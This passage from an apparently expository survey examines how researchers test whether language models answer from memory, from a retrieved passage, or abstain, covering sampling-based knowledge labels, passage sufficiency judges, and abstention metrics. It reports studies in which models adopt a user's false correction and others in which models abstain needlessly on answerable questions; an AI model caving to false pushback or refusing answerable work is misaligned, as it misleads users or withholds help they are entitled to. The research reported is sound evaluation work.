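Leaving out weak questions, which the model answers correctly only some of the time, makes the labels more reliable, because a question can then change from known to unknown only if the model goes from eight correct replies to none by chance. Aijaz and colleagues checked how stable their labels were by sampling eight new replies from one model, Gemma 4 12B, for each of 5,004 facts. The label stayed the same for 98.9% of unknown facts and 93.3% of known ones, but for only 59.6% of weak ones. Only one in 1,814 unknown facts became known.

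They also found that one wrong reply is usually enough to identify an unknown fact. When a single reply was wrong, the full set of eight gave the label "unknown" 91–97% of the time. That figure is high largely because of the facts they chose, since each model failed on 67–93% of them in each language. On easier questions, a wrong reply would more often come from a model that usually gets the answer right.

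If a test leaves out the middle, the remaining questions no longer represent what people ask. In the SliCK data, the model's top choice was correct with all ten prompts for 24% of questions, and none of the 170 replies was correct for 36%. The other 40% lay in between. After further training on a natural mix of questions, the model correctly answered 98% of new questions from the top group and 2% from the bottom group, but 68% and 14% from the two groups between them. There is no clear answer to whether the model should reply or abstain on questions from these two middle groups, and a test without them leaves that problem out.

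Leaving out weak facts can also make a method look better than it is. Aijaz and colleagues trained probes to predict from a model's hidden states, before it had written anything, whether it knew a fact. The probes ranked a random known fact above a random unknown one 89–95% of the time. But the researchers counted a fact as unknown only if none of eight replies was correct, and they left out weak facts. They acknowledge that the harder task of separating known, weak and unknown facts remains untested.

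Drawing equal numbers of known and unknown questions changes the mix of questions again. Even if the scores for the two groups are accurate, their average is a poor estimate of how often users will get a good reply, because users don't ask known and unknown questions in equal numbers. The test set also differs from model to model. From Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches, Kim and colleagues obtained between 520 and 894 usable test items for Mistral 7B and between 1,912 and 2,432 for Llama 3 8B, depending on the random seed.

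An evaluator can reuse some of one model's "unknown" labels for another model, but not its "known" labels. For questions in Arabic, Aijaz and colleagues compared pairs of models from different families and found that the facts unknown to both made up 75–91% of those unknown to at least one. For known facts, the overlap was as low as 16%. The overlap for unknown facts was high partly because there were so many of them, but it was larger than chance for every pair of models.

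### Errors that asking again does not remove

Repeated sampling averages out luck, but it doesn't correct for a grader that rejects the same correct answer every time. Aijaz and colleagues had an extreme case. They took their facts from Arabic Wikipedia, so their reference answers were in Arabic. When they asked in English in a pilot with 200 facts, only 6 counted as known. Adding aliases, or other accepted names for the same answer, raised the number to 30. Even then, their string-matching grader disagreed with a model judge on 4.6% to 13.4% of replies, depending on which model wrote them. In most of these disagreements, the judge accepted a reply that the string matcher rejected, so the true share of known facts was probably somewhat higher than they report.

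Wrongly accepted replies matter most for the "unknown" label, because one is enough to remove it. If a grader accepts 3% of wrong replies at random, a model that never gives the right answer still has a 26% chance of having at least one reply accepted in ten tries. Kim and colleagues' rule then excludes the question from the test, which is less harmful than mislabeling it.

The prompt can also change a label. In SliCK, the ten prompts for a question differed only in their worked examples, but this changed the model's top answer. When asked for the capital of Toledo District, in Belize, the model answered "Belmopan" after some sets of examples and "Punta Gorda", the correct answer, after others. The "unknown" group included more questions that the model later answered correctly when Gekhman and colleagues used fewer than ten prompts.

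The conversation before a question can have an even larger effect on the answer. In *Knowledge After Collapse*, Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026) studied what happens after a model accepts a user's false correction. They used only questions that a model had first answered correctly in two wordings, so a simple closed-book test would count each answer as known. They then argued for a wrong answer until the model adopted it, and asked the question again.

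Llama 3.2 3B, a small model, adopted the wrong answer to 46 of the questions in one part of the study. With the whole conversation still in its context, it answered 16 of the 46 correctly. When the researchers replaced the conversation with the original question and a neutral acknowledgement, it answered 42 correctly. The final question was the same both times. The effect was not statistically significant for the Qwen and DeepSeek models, so its size depends on the model, but it is a good reason to ask every closed-book question in a new conversation.

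A label may still be affected in this way even when repeated requests get identical replies. Dutta and colleagues set the temperature to 0, and every request they repeated within the corrected run produced the same output. But with the full conversation, the corrected run gave 16 correct answers out of 46, while an earlier run had given 7. The two runs differed in technical details, and the researchers did not isolate which detail caused the change.

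The evidence on wording is mixed. In another part of the study, Llama 3.2 3B was asked questions again right after it had adopted a wrong answer. It answered 24 of 47 correctly in their original wording and 29 in a new wording, a difference that could easily be chance. The wording of the user's argument mattered more. Averaged over twelve alternative scripts, three models adopted the wrong answer 13 to 29 percentage points less often than with the standard script.

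A hint can help a model produce an answer that it misses when asked repeatedly. *Knowing Without Naming* (2026) tested whether models could find a word from its definition. When a model failed, the researchers either let it try again or gave it the start of the word. On English items with only one acceptable answer, the hint recovered the word for 53.3 percentage points more of the items than the same number of extra tries did. Part of this gain may come from the hint ruling out other words. Against that explanation, models also reached the intended word more often than a decoy that fitted the definition equally well, but this result rests on few items and did not appear in Chinese.

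Aijaz and colleagues nevertheless argue that their unknown facts are missing from the models. They point out that for 91–98% of these facts, none of eight replies gave the right answer. But an evaluator would see eight failures with one prompt whether the fact is missing or the prompt fails to bring it out.

### Five statuses instead of two labels

The consistency rate ignores what the wrong replies were, whereas *KScope* takes them into account. It samples 100 replies, spread over 20 wordings of a multiple-choice question, and then applies four statistical tests in order:

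1. Are more than half of the replies invalid, because the model refuses or gives an answer that is not among the options? If so, its knowledge is absent.
2. Do the valid replies differ from an even spread over the options? If not, its knowledge is absent.
3. Which options stand out from the rest? With three options, this test normally leaves two.
4. Does one of the two remaining options clearly lead the other? If so, the knowledge is consistent, and if not, it is conflicting.

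Consistent knowledge is correct if the leading option is the right answer, and conflicting knowledge is correct if the right answer is one of the two leading options. With "absent", this makes five statuses. Suppose the Harrow Point question has the options 1871, 1868 and 1883, and the right answer is 1871. A model that chooses them 48, 44 and 8 times has conflicting correct knowledge, because a lead of 48 to 44 could be chance. If it chooses them 8, 82 and 10 times, its knowledge is consistent and wrong.

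A single measure of uncertainty would miss such differences. The paper compares a model that splits its replies 45%, 45% and 10% among three answers with one that splits them 60%, 20% and 20%. Both distributions have an entropy of about 1.37 bits, but only the second has a single most common answer.

The statuses show whether the model prefers one answer, but they do not measure how dependable that preference is. If the correct answer is 1871 and the model chooses it in 55 of 100 replies, 1868 in 35 and 1883 in 10, the lead of 55 to 35 is statistically significant. The status is therefore "consistent correct", even though the model is wrong almost half the time. With the same 55% chance per try, it would get eight or more out of ten only about 10% of the time, so Kim and colleagues would nearly always discard the question.

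The second test marks a question "absent" when the replies give too little evidence of a preference, so a larger sample might still reveal a slight one. The researchers chose 100 replies because the statuses stopped changing much at that point, but they checked this with only one model on one set of medical questions. The method is simplest with fixed options, which give the model something to guess from. For open questions, the evaluator must first group replies that mean the same thing.

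If the passage doesn't help, a model should reply "I don't know" both when it has no knowledge of the answer and when its knowledge is consistently wrong. But an evaluator who compares the model's replies with one another will see no sign of doubt in the second case, because the wrong replies agree.

### Facts that a model could not have learned

An evaluator can avoid sampling by asking about things that did not exist when the model was trained. For *REPLIQA*, Monteiro, Noël and colleagues (2024) hired people to write 17,954 documents about imaginary people, places and events. Other workers wrote five questions about each document, 89,770 in all. The tested models did poorly on these questions without the documents. On TriviaQA, an older set of quiz questions about real facts, removing its documents made little difference.

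In *NeoQA*, Glockner, Jiang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o invent 15 series of news events and write articles about them. They compared the invented names with Wikipedia to avoid well-known real ones. GPT-4o could still have retold a real story under new names, so at each stage it proposed several incompatible continuations and the researchers' program picked one at random.

Using invented facts guarantees more than sampling can. Even after 299 failures in a row, a model's success rate could still be 1%, whereas a model that was never trained on an invented fact has nothing to recall. The guarantee also covers every model at once and needs no cut-off. But it holds only while the documents stay out of training data. Glockner and colleagues encrypted their files to prevent this, and Monteiro and colleagues released theirs in five parts to delay it. The last of those parts came out in June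 2025, so newer models may have trained on all five.

Real events that happened after training offer a weaker guarantee that a model doesn't know the answers, because the date its knowledge ends is uncertain. Glockner and colleagues gave GPT-4 Turbo weekly news quizzes without any articles. Its stated cut-off was December 2023, but its accuracy fell sharply around March 2023. It still did better than chance on news from after the cut-off, as models did in *OKBench*. Once a newer model trains on the same news, the answers are no longer unknown to it.

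Using invented facts does not rule out guessing either. In one question, Monteiro and colleagues ask which incident on a certain date drew attention to security breaches in educational institutions. The answer is a ransomware attack on Greenfield University. A model that has never seen the document could guess "a ransomware attack" and get partial credit for the words it shares with the correct answer.

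The main limitation of invented facts is that no model knows them beforehand. Questions about them can test whether a model reads a helpful passage and whether it abstains when the passage is useless, but not whether a model that knows the answer will still give it when the passage is about something else.

Invented questions may also be easier for a model to recognise as unknown. The model has never seen the name Greenfield University in this connection, and an unfamiliar name may be enough to make it abstain. Real users more often ask about a familiar person or place for which the model lacks one fact. Gekhman and colleagues decided against using invented facts in their SliCK study because such facts might behave differently from real ones.

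Invented questions are still useful for checking the sampling procedure. If the documents have not leaked, any closed-book reply marked correct must come from a guess or a grading error. An evaluator can therefore use the share of invented questions not labeled "unknown" to estimate how often guesses and grading errors affect the labels on similar real questions.

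## Deciding whether a passage supplies the answer

Once an evaluator knows whether a model can answer the Harrow Point question from memory, they have to decide whether the passage supplies the answer. Researchers use three criteria: the passage contains the answer string, here "1871"; the passage is sufficient, meaning that a careful reader can determine the answer from it; or the model being tested answers correctly when given the passage. A passage can meet one of these criteria without meeting the others.

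| Passage | Contains "1871" | Sufficient | When a model answers correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The keepers at Harrow Point repainted the tower in 1871." | yes | no | if it remembers the date, or copies the only year in the passage |
| "The masons at Harrow Point finished the tower in 1869, and the keepers first lit the lamp two years later." | no | yes | if it adds two to 1869, or remembers the date |
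| "At Carrick Ness, the next light up the coast, the keepers first lit the lamp in 1883." | no | no | if it remembers the date |

A model that answers "1869" when given the second passage has failed even though the passage was sufficient. A model that has memorized the answer, 1871, may answer correctly with all three passages.

### Judging the text

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines sufficiency as a property of a question and a passage together. A passage is sufficient for a question if at least one answer is plausible given the information in it. A plausible answer is one of the right kind, such as a place for a question about a birthplace.

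Their examples are stricter than this definition. For "What country does Ali live in?", they count "Ali lives in Paris" as insufficient because there is also a Paris in Texas, although France is a plausible answer. If the passage adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille, they count it as sufficient. The passage must therefore settle the answer, but the reader may use common knowledge, such as that no train runs from Texas to France. The judge decides how much common knowledge to allow.

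The definition does not require a passage to match a reference answer, so a passage that wrongly dates the Harrow Point lamp to 1868 also counts as sufficient. Joren and colleagues wanted a criterion that a working system could apply before anyone knows the right answer. In a one-passage test, the evaluator has the reference answer and should also check that the passage agrees with it.

To apply the definition to whole datasets, the researchers prompted Gemini 1.5 Pro to work through a list of sub-questions and then give a verdict. They compared its verdicts with human labels for 115 difficult question-passage pairs, and tested three alternatives. The alternatives included FLAMe, a smaller model built for rating text, and an entailment model, which checks whether the passage implies the reference answer.

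| Method | Needs the reference answer | Accuracy | Sufficient passages it found | Passages it accepted that were sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, with one worked example | no | 93.0% | 93.5% | 93.5% |
| FLAMe | no | 87.8% | 93.5% | 85.3% |
| Entailment model | yes | 82.6% | 72.6% | 93.8% |
| Passage contains the answer string | yes | 80.9% | 75.8% | 87.0% |

Checking whether a passage contains the answer string missed about a quarter of the sufficient passages, and 13% of the passages it accepted were insufficient. The automatic rater did better, but it was tested on only 115 pairs, so its true accuracy could be anywhere from about 87% to 96%.

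### What models do with an insufficient passage

Joren and colleagues also gave these questions and passages to five models and recorded how they replied. The table shows percentages of replies.

| Model | Wrong, sufficient passage | Wrong, insufficient passage | Abstained, insufficient passage | Correct, insufficient passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 14.3 | 40.4 | 50.0 | 9.6 |
| GPT-4o | 12.7 | 15.4 | 61.5 | 23.1 |
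| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.2 | 36.5 | 53.8 | 9.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 17.5 | 19.2 | 73.1 | 7.7 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 25.4 | 34.6 | 55.8 | 9.6 |

These models are from 2024, and there were only about 52 insufficient passages, so a single reply changes a percentage by about 2 points. Even so, every model gave wrong answers to at least 15% of the questions with insufficient passages.

In a more dramatic and often repeated result, wrong answers rise from 10.2% with no passage to 66.1% with an insufficient one. This result is for Gemma alone and comes from *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation*, a blog post by two of the researchers, Rashtchian and Juan (2025). *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (Chen, Hua and Xiao, 2026) quotes it without naming the model, which makes it look like a finding about language models in general.

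The two percentages probably also cover different questions. In Joren and colleagues' breakdown of their results, the figures without passages cover a whole dataset, while the figures for insufficient passages cover only the questions with such passages. If those questions were harder, their difficulty explains part of the rise. On the human-labeled pairs, Gemma was wrong 34.6% of the time with an insufficient passage.

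A correct answer is poor evidence that the passage was sufficient, because models can also answer correctly when it isn't. On three standard datasets, the stronger models correctly answered 35–62% of the questions with insufficient passages. Memory and lucky guesses explain many of these correct answers, but some remained after the researchers removed the questions that a model could answer without a passage.

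### Judging by the model's own success

Kim and colleagues nevertheless use the model's answers to decide whether a passage is relevant. They repeat their closed-book test with the passage in the prompt, and call the passage relevant if the consistency rate is above the same threshold and irrelevant if it is zero. Their candidates for irrelevant passages are the ones closest in meaning to the relevant passage, so that irrelevant passages can't be identified by subject alone.

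A model that answers correctly when given a passage may already have known the answer, so a correct answer alone doesn't show that the passage helped. Kim and colleagues reduce this problem by starting from passages that contain the answer string.

The "irrelevant" label has a more serious problem with known questions. A passage gets the label only if a model that reliably gave the right date closed-book fails every time it is given the passage. If the model still answers 1871 with the Carrick Ness passage, the filter rejects the passage, although it contains nothing about Harrow Point. The filter therefore keeps only passages that mislead the model or otherwise stop it from giving an answer it knows.

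Their results fit this explanation. With an ordinary prompt containing the passage, the four models answered between 49.85% and 49.97% of the Natural Questions items correctly. Half of the items had relevant passages, so the models would get almost exactly this score if they answered nearly all of those items correctly and nearly all of the others wrongly, including the ones whose answers they knew. If so, the test measures how well models answer when given passages selected because they misled them, which is harder than answering when given irrelevant passages in general.

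Selecting relevant passages by whether the model answers correctly with them removes passages that contain the answer but that the model misreads, so the test will miss most reading failures. The resulting relevance labels also apply to only one model, since the same passage can help one model and not another, as *LLM-Specific Utility for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) notes.

A graded score avoids the cut-offs. *Redefining Retrieval Evaluation in the Era of LLMs* (2025) scores a passage by the probability that the model answers rather than abstains when given that passage. The score is positive if the passage contains the answer and negative if it does not, and the size of a negative score is called the distracting effect. This assumes that a model given one relevant passage either answers correctly or abstains, but the models that Joren and colleagues tested gave wrong answers to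 3–25% of the questions that had sufficient passages. A passage without the answer also gets a negative score when the model ignores it and answers correctly from memory.

For a one-passage test, it is better to start by judging whether the passage supplies the answer. If it does and the model fails, the evaluator can record a reading failure instead of concluding that the answer was missing.

### Judging sufficiency before the model answers

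Chen and colleagues also treat sufficiency as a property of the question and the passages, and they try to measure it before a model writes an answer. They first checked whether the answering model could judge sufficiency itself. They told 12 open models to reply "unanswerable" when the answer was missing, but the models answered between 40.0% and 99.3% of 300 questions with insufficient passages. The models also refused up to 29.7% of 300 questions with sufficient passages.

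Their detector, RINSE, adds up three scores, after adjusting each for the number of passages:

- **Coverage:** whether each part of the question has a match somewhere in the passages.
- **Answer span:** whether a small reading model prefers some phrase in a passage to giving no answer.
- **Joint reading:** whether another small model's hidden states, after it reads the passages together, resemble those it has for sufficient passages.

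Chen and colleagues tested RINSE on pairs containing a sufficient and an insufficient version of the same example, and measured how often it gave the sufficient one the higher score. It averaged 83.7% over six datasets, where chance is 50%. The best earlier method they tested scored 74.6%. GPT-6 Luna, a much larger model given the *Sufficient Context* prompt, scored 78.4%.

The comparison with GPT-6 Luna favors RINSE, because Luna gave only yes/no verdicts. Luna gave both sides the same verdict on 26–57% of the pairs, depending on the dataset, and the researchers counted each tie as half right. If 40% of the pairs were ties, a score of 78.4% would mean Luna ordered about 97% of the other pairs correctly. On SQuAD 2.0, which has one passage per question, RINSE scored 68.4% and Luna 79.9%.

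RINSE is also a weak safeguard so far. When the researchers used it to decide whether to call the 12 open models, the share of insufficient cases that got an answer fell from 63.6% to 51.1%, but the share of sufficient cases that got one also fell, from 86.1% to 78.3%. RINSE's main advantage is speed, at about 37 milliseconds per question.

### Random, similar and edited passages

A detector's or model's performance depends heavily on how the evaluator makes passages that lack the answer. Passages paired with questions at random are the easiest to spot. On SQuAD 2.0, Chen and colleagues counted how many of a question's words occurred in the passage. This count alone separated answerable questions from unrelated ones 99.3% of the time, but it separated them from unanswerable questions that people had written to fit the passage only 57.3% of the time. A model that abstains when given a random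 passage may be responding only to the difference in topic.

A passage on the same topic as the question is a harder test. Rashtchian and Juan give the example of a question asking which famous laboratory had the room 404 that the "Page Not Found" error code is named after. A passage explaining what a 404 error means is relevant, but it doesn't name the laboratory. Because a passage on the same topic may happen to contain the answer, someone has to check each one.

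Another option is to start with a sufficient passage and delete one piece of it. Almost everything else stays the same, so a change in the model's reply is easier to attribute to the missing information. But the deleted piece may not be needed to answer the question. *Load-Bearing Context* (Majmudar and Filatova, 2026) addresses this with puzzles from the United Kingdom Linguistics Olympiad. Each puzzle gives example sentences in an unfamiliar language with their translations, and the solver uses them to translate new sentences.

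For each example *j*, their Question Damage Score is

*D*(*j*) = the number of questions that need a word found in example *j* and in no other example

In a puzzle on Pali, an ancient Indian language, only one example contains *hoti* ("is"). Deleting that example removes a word that two questions need, so its *D* is 2. Of the 53 puzzles, 46 had at least one example with *D* above zero. In the other seven, no single deletion removed a word that a question needed.

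The researchers made two altered versions of each puzzle, one with a random example deleted and one with the highest-scoring example deleted. They told three models to reply "N/A" to any question they could not answer from the examples. Across the 106 altered puzzles, the deletions led GPT-5.4 to abstain on none, Gemini 3 Flash on two and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 21. Ten of Claude's abstentions followed random deletions and 11 followed targeted ones, so deleting the highest-scoring example made Claude little more likely to abstain than deleting a random one.

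Gemini 3 Flash also scored at least as well as before on altered versions of 21 puzzles, though it had judged those versions unsolvable. On seven it scored higher. It may have answered from memory, since the puzzles are public, but these scores are limited evidence of that. A deletion often damages only a few of a puzzle's questions, so the overall score may not change. Each model also tried each version only once, so some of the gains could be chance.

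The score can also overstate the damage. It uses words as the units of information, but a solver may work out a missing word from related forms. The same can happen in an ordinary passage. Suppose a text says that the keepers first lit the lamp in 1871, two years after the masons finished the tower in 1869. Deleting "in 1871" removes the only copy of the answer, but the passage is still sufficient because a reader can add two years to 1869. Majmudar and Filatova acknowledge this limit and describe their score as an approximation rather than proof that a puzzle can't be solved.

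### Passages that name only a broader category

A passage can also be accurate but too general. Asked which disease the drug lovastatin treats, a model may find only "hyperlipidemia", or high levels of fats in the blood, when the reference answer is a specific inherited form. Rayeed, Stewart and Ma (2026), in *CLADE*, sorted passages about drugs into three types:

- **Named:** the passage gives the exact disease.
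- **Family-only:** it gives only a broader group to which the disease belongs.
- **Silent:** it discusses the drug but mentions neither the disease nor its group.

Each of the 856 multiple-choice questions listed five diseases and the option "Not enough information to tell". Where possible, the wrong diseases were close relatives of the right one, so that the name of their group would not rule them out. The main analysis used the 481 questions in which all four wrong diseases were close relatives. The table shows how often models abstained.

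| Model | Named | Family-only | Silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.5% | 55.3% | 83.8% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 7.5% | 18.1% | 45.0% |
| Granite 3.1 8B | 19.8% | 43.3% | 75.0% |

Qwen2.5-7B abstained 28.5 percentage points less often with family-only passages than with silent ones, but the two kinds of passage were paired with different questions. Without any passage, the model abstained on 32.1% of the family-only questions and 59.4% of the silent ones. The passages therefore account for only about 1 point of the gap, which is well within chance. With the same correction, the average effect across the three models was 13.8 points, and it came from OLMo and Granite.

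A second experiment gives cleaner evidence because it keeps the questions the same. The researchers took 130 questions whose passages named the disease and made two edited versions of each passage. One replaced the disease with its broader group, and the other deleted every sentence that mentioned it. Qwen2.5-7B abstained on 43.8% of questions when the passage named the group and on 70.0% when those sentences were deleted. Averaged over the three models, naming the group reduced abstention by 17.4 percentage points. The reduction was 27.7 points in a similar test on which species eat, parasitize or pollinate which others.

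In the edited drug passages, naming the group raised correct answers by 12.3 points and wrong answers by 5.1 points. This may have helped models retrieve a disease they already associated with the drug, or it may have ruled out some options, since not all the wrong diseases in these 130 questions were closely related to the correct one. In the main comparison, where all the wrong diseases were closely related to the correct one, slightly more than half of the extra answers were wrong.

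Compared with closed-book answers, wrong answers fell by 11.0 points with family-only passages and by 18.8 points with silent ones. Rashtchian and Juan, by contrast, report a rise for Gemma. *CLADE* differs in always offering an option to abstain and in comparing the same questions with and without the passage, and either difference could help explain the opposite results.

Telling the models to abstain when a passage names only a broad category made them abstain more often in general, but did not teach them to recognize such passages. Abstention rose by 15.2 points with passages that named only the disease family, but also by 9.1 points with passages that named the disease itself.

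### Is "absent from the passage" a yes-or-no matter?

Apart from disagreements over common knowledge, a passage either settles one exact answer or doesn't, but passages that don't can still differ in how much information they give the reader. Rayeed and colleagues found that, once the right group is known, a standard classification of diseases narrows the answer to a list with a median of 14 candidates, which includes the correct disease 98.5% of the time.

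That classification covers 11,788 diseases. If they were all equally likely beforehand, identifying one would take log₂ 11,788 ≈ 13.5 bits, and narrowing them to 14 would supply log₂(11,788/14) ≈ 9.7 bits. The real gain is smaller, because anyone who knows something about the drug can already rule out most diseases. The passage can still be very informative for an open question, but it doesn't help with a multiple-choice question whose options all come from the named group.

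Whether a passage is enough to answer a question also depends on what the model has already learned. Joren and colleagues discuss the question of which role an actress in the film *Claudine's Return* played in a television series. The passage lists the film's actresses but not their television roles. A model that has learned the roles but not the film's cast can answer only by combining what it has learned with the passage. Counting this question as unanswerable would penalize a correct answer.

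To catch passages that supply the answer, an evaluator can take the questions the model doesn't know, sample its answers with the passage included, and drop any question it gets right. The evaluator should not use this filter on questions the model already knows, because it would select passages that mislead the model. For those questions, the evaluator should judge the text of the passage instead.

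Passages that narrow the answer without settling it need a separate label and should preferably be tested with open questions. Rayeed and colleagues removed the options from 120 questions and gave models passages that identified only the disease family. No model named the exact disease, but 17.5–45.0% of replies, depending on the model, named the broader group. A reply such as "a form of hyperlipidemia" is true and supported by the passage, though less specific than the reference answer. A test that accepts only the exact disease or "I don't know" would mark it wrong.

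## Crossing what the model knows with what the passage says

An evaluator who labels both what the model knows and what the passage says can sort every test item into one of four cells. The model should give a particular reply to the Harrow Point question in each cell.

| | Passage gives the date, 1871 | Passage is about Carrick Ness |
|---|---|---|
| **Model knows the date** | "1871" | "1871", from memory |
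| **Model doesn't know the date** | "1871", from the passage | "I don't know" |

### The argument for the design

The case for testing models this way is a short argument:

1. Each question has a reliable label for memory: the model knows the answer or it doesn't.
2. Each passage has a reliable label too: it supplies the answer or it doesn't.
3. Each of the four combinations has exactly one correct behaviour.
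4. Therefore, when a model behaves wrongly, the evaluator can locate the error from the cell in which it occurred.

Suppose a model given the Carrick Ness passage replies "1883". It should have given the correct date if it knew it, and abstained if it didn't. If the model answers the same question wrongly with the Harrow Point passage, it has failed to use a text that contains the answer.

The first two premises are only approximately true, since a label based on ten replies can be wrong and people can disagree about what a passage settles. The third is the evaluator's choice. A company may want an assistant that answers only from its own documents, and would then count answering "1871" from memory as a fault. Evaluators may also disagree about lucky guesses. Sun, Xie and colleagues (2025) use the four cells to train models in *Divide-Then-Align*. When neither the model's memory nor the passage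 has the answer, they train the model to prefer "I don't know" even to the correct answer, because they worry that rewarding unsupported answers encourages speculation.

Sun and colleagues' experiments give some evidence that both labels are needed. They started from a version of Llama 2 7B that other researchers had trained to cope with poor search results, and gave it three retrieved passages per question. After training with both labels, the model answered correctly or justifiably abstained on 64.1% of test questions. With the passage label alone, that figure was 58.9%, and accuracy on known questions with useless passages fell from 68.9% to 43.4%. With the memory label alone, it was 45.8%, and accuracy on unknown questions with helpful passages fell from 52.8% to 23.1%. They graded the models by the same four cells they had used for training, which favors the version trained on all four.

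The argument also requires that the evaluator not assign a label by looking at the behaviour the test will grade, a condition the premises leave out. A teacher who fills an exam with questions a pupil has just failed learns little from the pupil's mark. Kim and colleagues broke this condition when they chose their passages, so some of their scores can be predicted without running the test.

### Building the 2024 testbed

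Kim and colleagues built a separate set of items for each of four models. They took questions of up to 50 words, with answers of up to 10, from Natural Questions, TriviaQA and HotpotQA. HotpotQA questions need facts from two linked Wikipedia paragraphs. Each question had a 100-word passage and the closed-book label described earlier: known if at least eight of ten replies were correct, unknown if none was. Three steps remained:

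1. Ask each question ten times with its own passage, and keep it only if at least eight replies are correct. This check removes extracts that contain the answer but have lost the sentences needed to recognise it.
2. Ask it ten times with a similar passage from another question, and keep it only if all ten replies are wrong.
3. Draw equal numbers of known and unknown questions, and test each question twice, once with the relevant passage and once with the irrelevant one.

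The four cells are therefore the same size. Three of them, or 75% of the items, are answerable, and the remaining 25% are unanswerable.

### Five outcomes and three scores

For the final test, the model gives one reply per item, always taking its top choice of word. There are five possible outcomes:

| | Correct answer | Wrong answer | Abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Answerable item** | *N*₁ | *N*₂ | *N*₃ |
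| **Unanswerable item** | *N*₄ | *N*₄ | *N*₅ |

Any answer to an unanswerable item counts as an error, even if it is right. A perfect model produces only outcomes *N*₁ and *N*₅.

Two of the scores combine precision and recall in the same way as the F1 score for a short answer, but they count items instead of words.

- **Answer F1** has precision *N*₁ / (*N*₁ + *N*₂ + *N*₄), the share of the model's answers that are correct, and recall *N*₁ / (*N*₁ + *N*₂ + *N*₃), the share of answerable items it gets right.
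- **Abstention F1** has precision *N*₅ / (*N*₃ + *N*₅), the share of abstentions that are justified, and recall *N*₅ / (*N*₄ + *N*₅), the share of unanswerable items on which it abstains.

The third score comes from Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Rejection Improves Reliability*, who devised it for questions without passages. With *A* as the share of items that the model answers,

Reliability Score = *A* × coverage + (1 − *A*) × accuracy

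Accuracy is *N*₁/*N*, where *N* is the number of items. Coverage, which Xu and colleagues call truthfulness, is the share of replies that are not wrong answers. The more often a model answers rather than abstains, the more weight the score puts on avoiding errors and the less it puts on giving correct answers.

Kim and colleagues give the formula for coverage as (*N*₁ + *N*₃ + *N*₅)/*N*, which counts every abstention as harmless. Their published scores instead fit (*N*₁ + *N*₅)/*N*, which counts only justified abstentions as harmless. For Llama 3 8B with an instruction to abstain, the printed formula would give a coverage of about 86%, but the paper reports 57.27%.

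### Results for Llama 3 8B

The testbed compares several ways of getting an answer from the same model. The passage-only prompt supplies the passage and the question, and the abstention prompt adds an instruction to abstain. Adaptive contrastive decoding (ACD), an earlier method, combines the model's predictions with and without the passage but cannot abstain.

The new method, contrastive decoding with abstention (CDA), needs no training. For each word of the answer, the model scores the possible next words under three prompts: the question alone, the passage and question, and the abstention prompt. CDA adds the three sets of scores with weights *w*ₚ, *w*꜀ and 1 − *w*ₚ − *w*꜀. Each of the first two prompts gets a large weight if it makes the model much less uncertain about the next word (measured by entropy) than a prompt with placeholders for the question and passage. (The printed formula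 subtracts the two entropies in the opposite order, which would reward uncertainty and is probably a misprint.) If neither prompt helps, most of the weight goes to the abstention prompt. A variant, CDA-M, smooths the weights by carrying over 70% of their previous values. In one example, the question asks what "IB board" stands for and the passage is about the International Bank for Reconstruction and Development. CDA gave the name of the bank, while CDA-M correctly answered "International Baccalaureate Board". CDA-M took about 2.5 times as long as the passage-only prompt.

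The table shows the scores of Llama 3 8B on Natural Questions, with those of a perfect model for comparison.

| | Perfect model | Passage-only prompt | Abstention prompt | ACD | CDA-M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer F1 | 100 | 57.26 | 60.22 | 71.36 | 73.15 |
| Abstention F1 | 100 | 2.18 | 52.05 | 0.92 | 55.47 |
| Accuracy | 75 | 49.95 | 38.36 | 62.39 | 53.16 |
| Coverage | 100 | 50.23 | 57.27 | 62.50 | 68.30 |
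| Reliability Score | 93.75 | 50.22 | 48.17 | 62.50 | 63.72 |

The study's four models (Llama 3 8B, two sizes of Llama 2, and Mistral 7B) date from 2023 and 2024, so their scores are a poor guide to current models, but they still help show how the test works.

Because the cell sizes are fixed, the scores determine the five outcomes. *N*₁ is the accuracy, *N*₅ is the coverage minus the accuracy, and the rest follow from answer F1. The numbers below are per 100 items and are approximate because the published scores are averages over three random draws.

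| Outcome | Perfect model | Passage-only prompt | Abstention prompt | ACD | CDA-M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable, correct | 75 | 50 | 38 | 62 | 53 |
| Answerable, wrong | 0 | 25 | 8 | 13 | 7 |
| Answerable, abstained | 0 | 0 | 29 | 0 | 15 |
| Unanswerable, answered | 0 | 25 | 6 | 25 | 10 |
| Unanswerable, abstained | 25 | 0 | 19 | 0 | 15 |

With the abstention prompt, Llama 3 8B abstained on 19 of the 25 unanswerable items, but also on 29 of the 75 answerable ones. CDA-M abstained on 15 of each. It caught fewer unanswerable items, but its abstention F1 is higher because it made fewer needless abstentions.

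### What the Reliability Score leaves out

ACD gave about 37 wrong answers per 100 items and CDA-M about 17, yet their Reliability Scores differ by little more than a point. With the version of coverage that fits the published results, the score simplifies to

Reliability Score = *N*₁/*N* + *A* × *N*₅/*N*

Neither a wrong answer nor a needless abstention adds to the score, but a needless abstention lowers it slightly more because it reduces *A*. Someone who thinks a wrong answer is worse than "I don't know" would want the wrong answer to lower the score more.

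The choice of formula also affects the ranking. The abstention prompt's published score is 48.17, slightly below the passage-only prompt's 50.22. With the printed formula for coverage, the abstention prompt would score about 63 and the passage-only prompt about 50. CDA-M would score about 74 and ACD about 63. An evaluator comparing scores between papers therefore has to check which abstentions each paper counted.

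Even a perfect model can't reach 100. It answers 75% of the items, so its score is 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.9375, or 93.75 out of 100. In general, if a share *u* of the items is unanswerable, the highest possible score is 1 − *u*².

This maximum changes with the mix of questions. Sun and colleagues kept the natural mix in their test data. For Llama 3 8B, about 32% of the items from Natural Questions were unanswerable, which gives a maximum of 89.7. In another dataset, WebQuestions, 42% were unanswerable, which gives a maximum of 82.3. A score of 80 is therefore close to the maximum on WebQuestions but well below it on the balanced testbed.

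The balanced mix also gives much more weight to known questions with useless passages, which made up about 3% of the Natural Questions items in the natural mix, compared with 25% in the testbed.

### What the filter decides in advance

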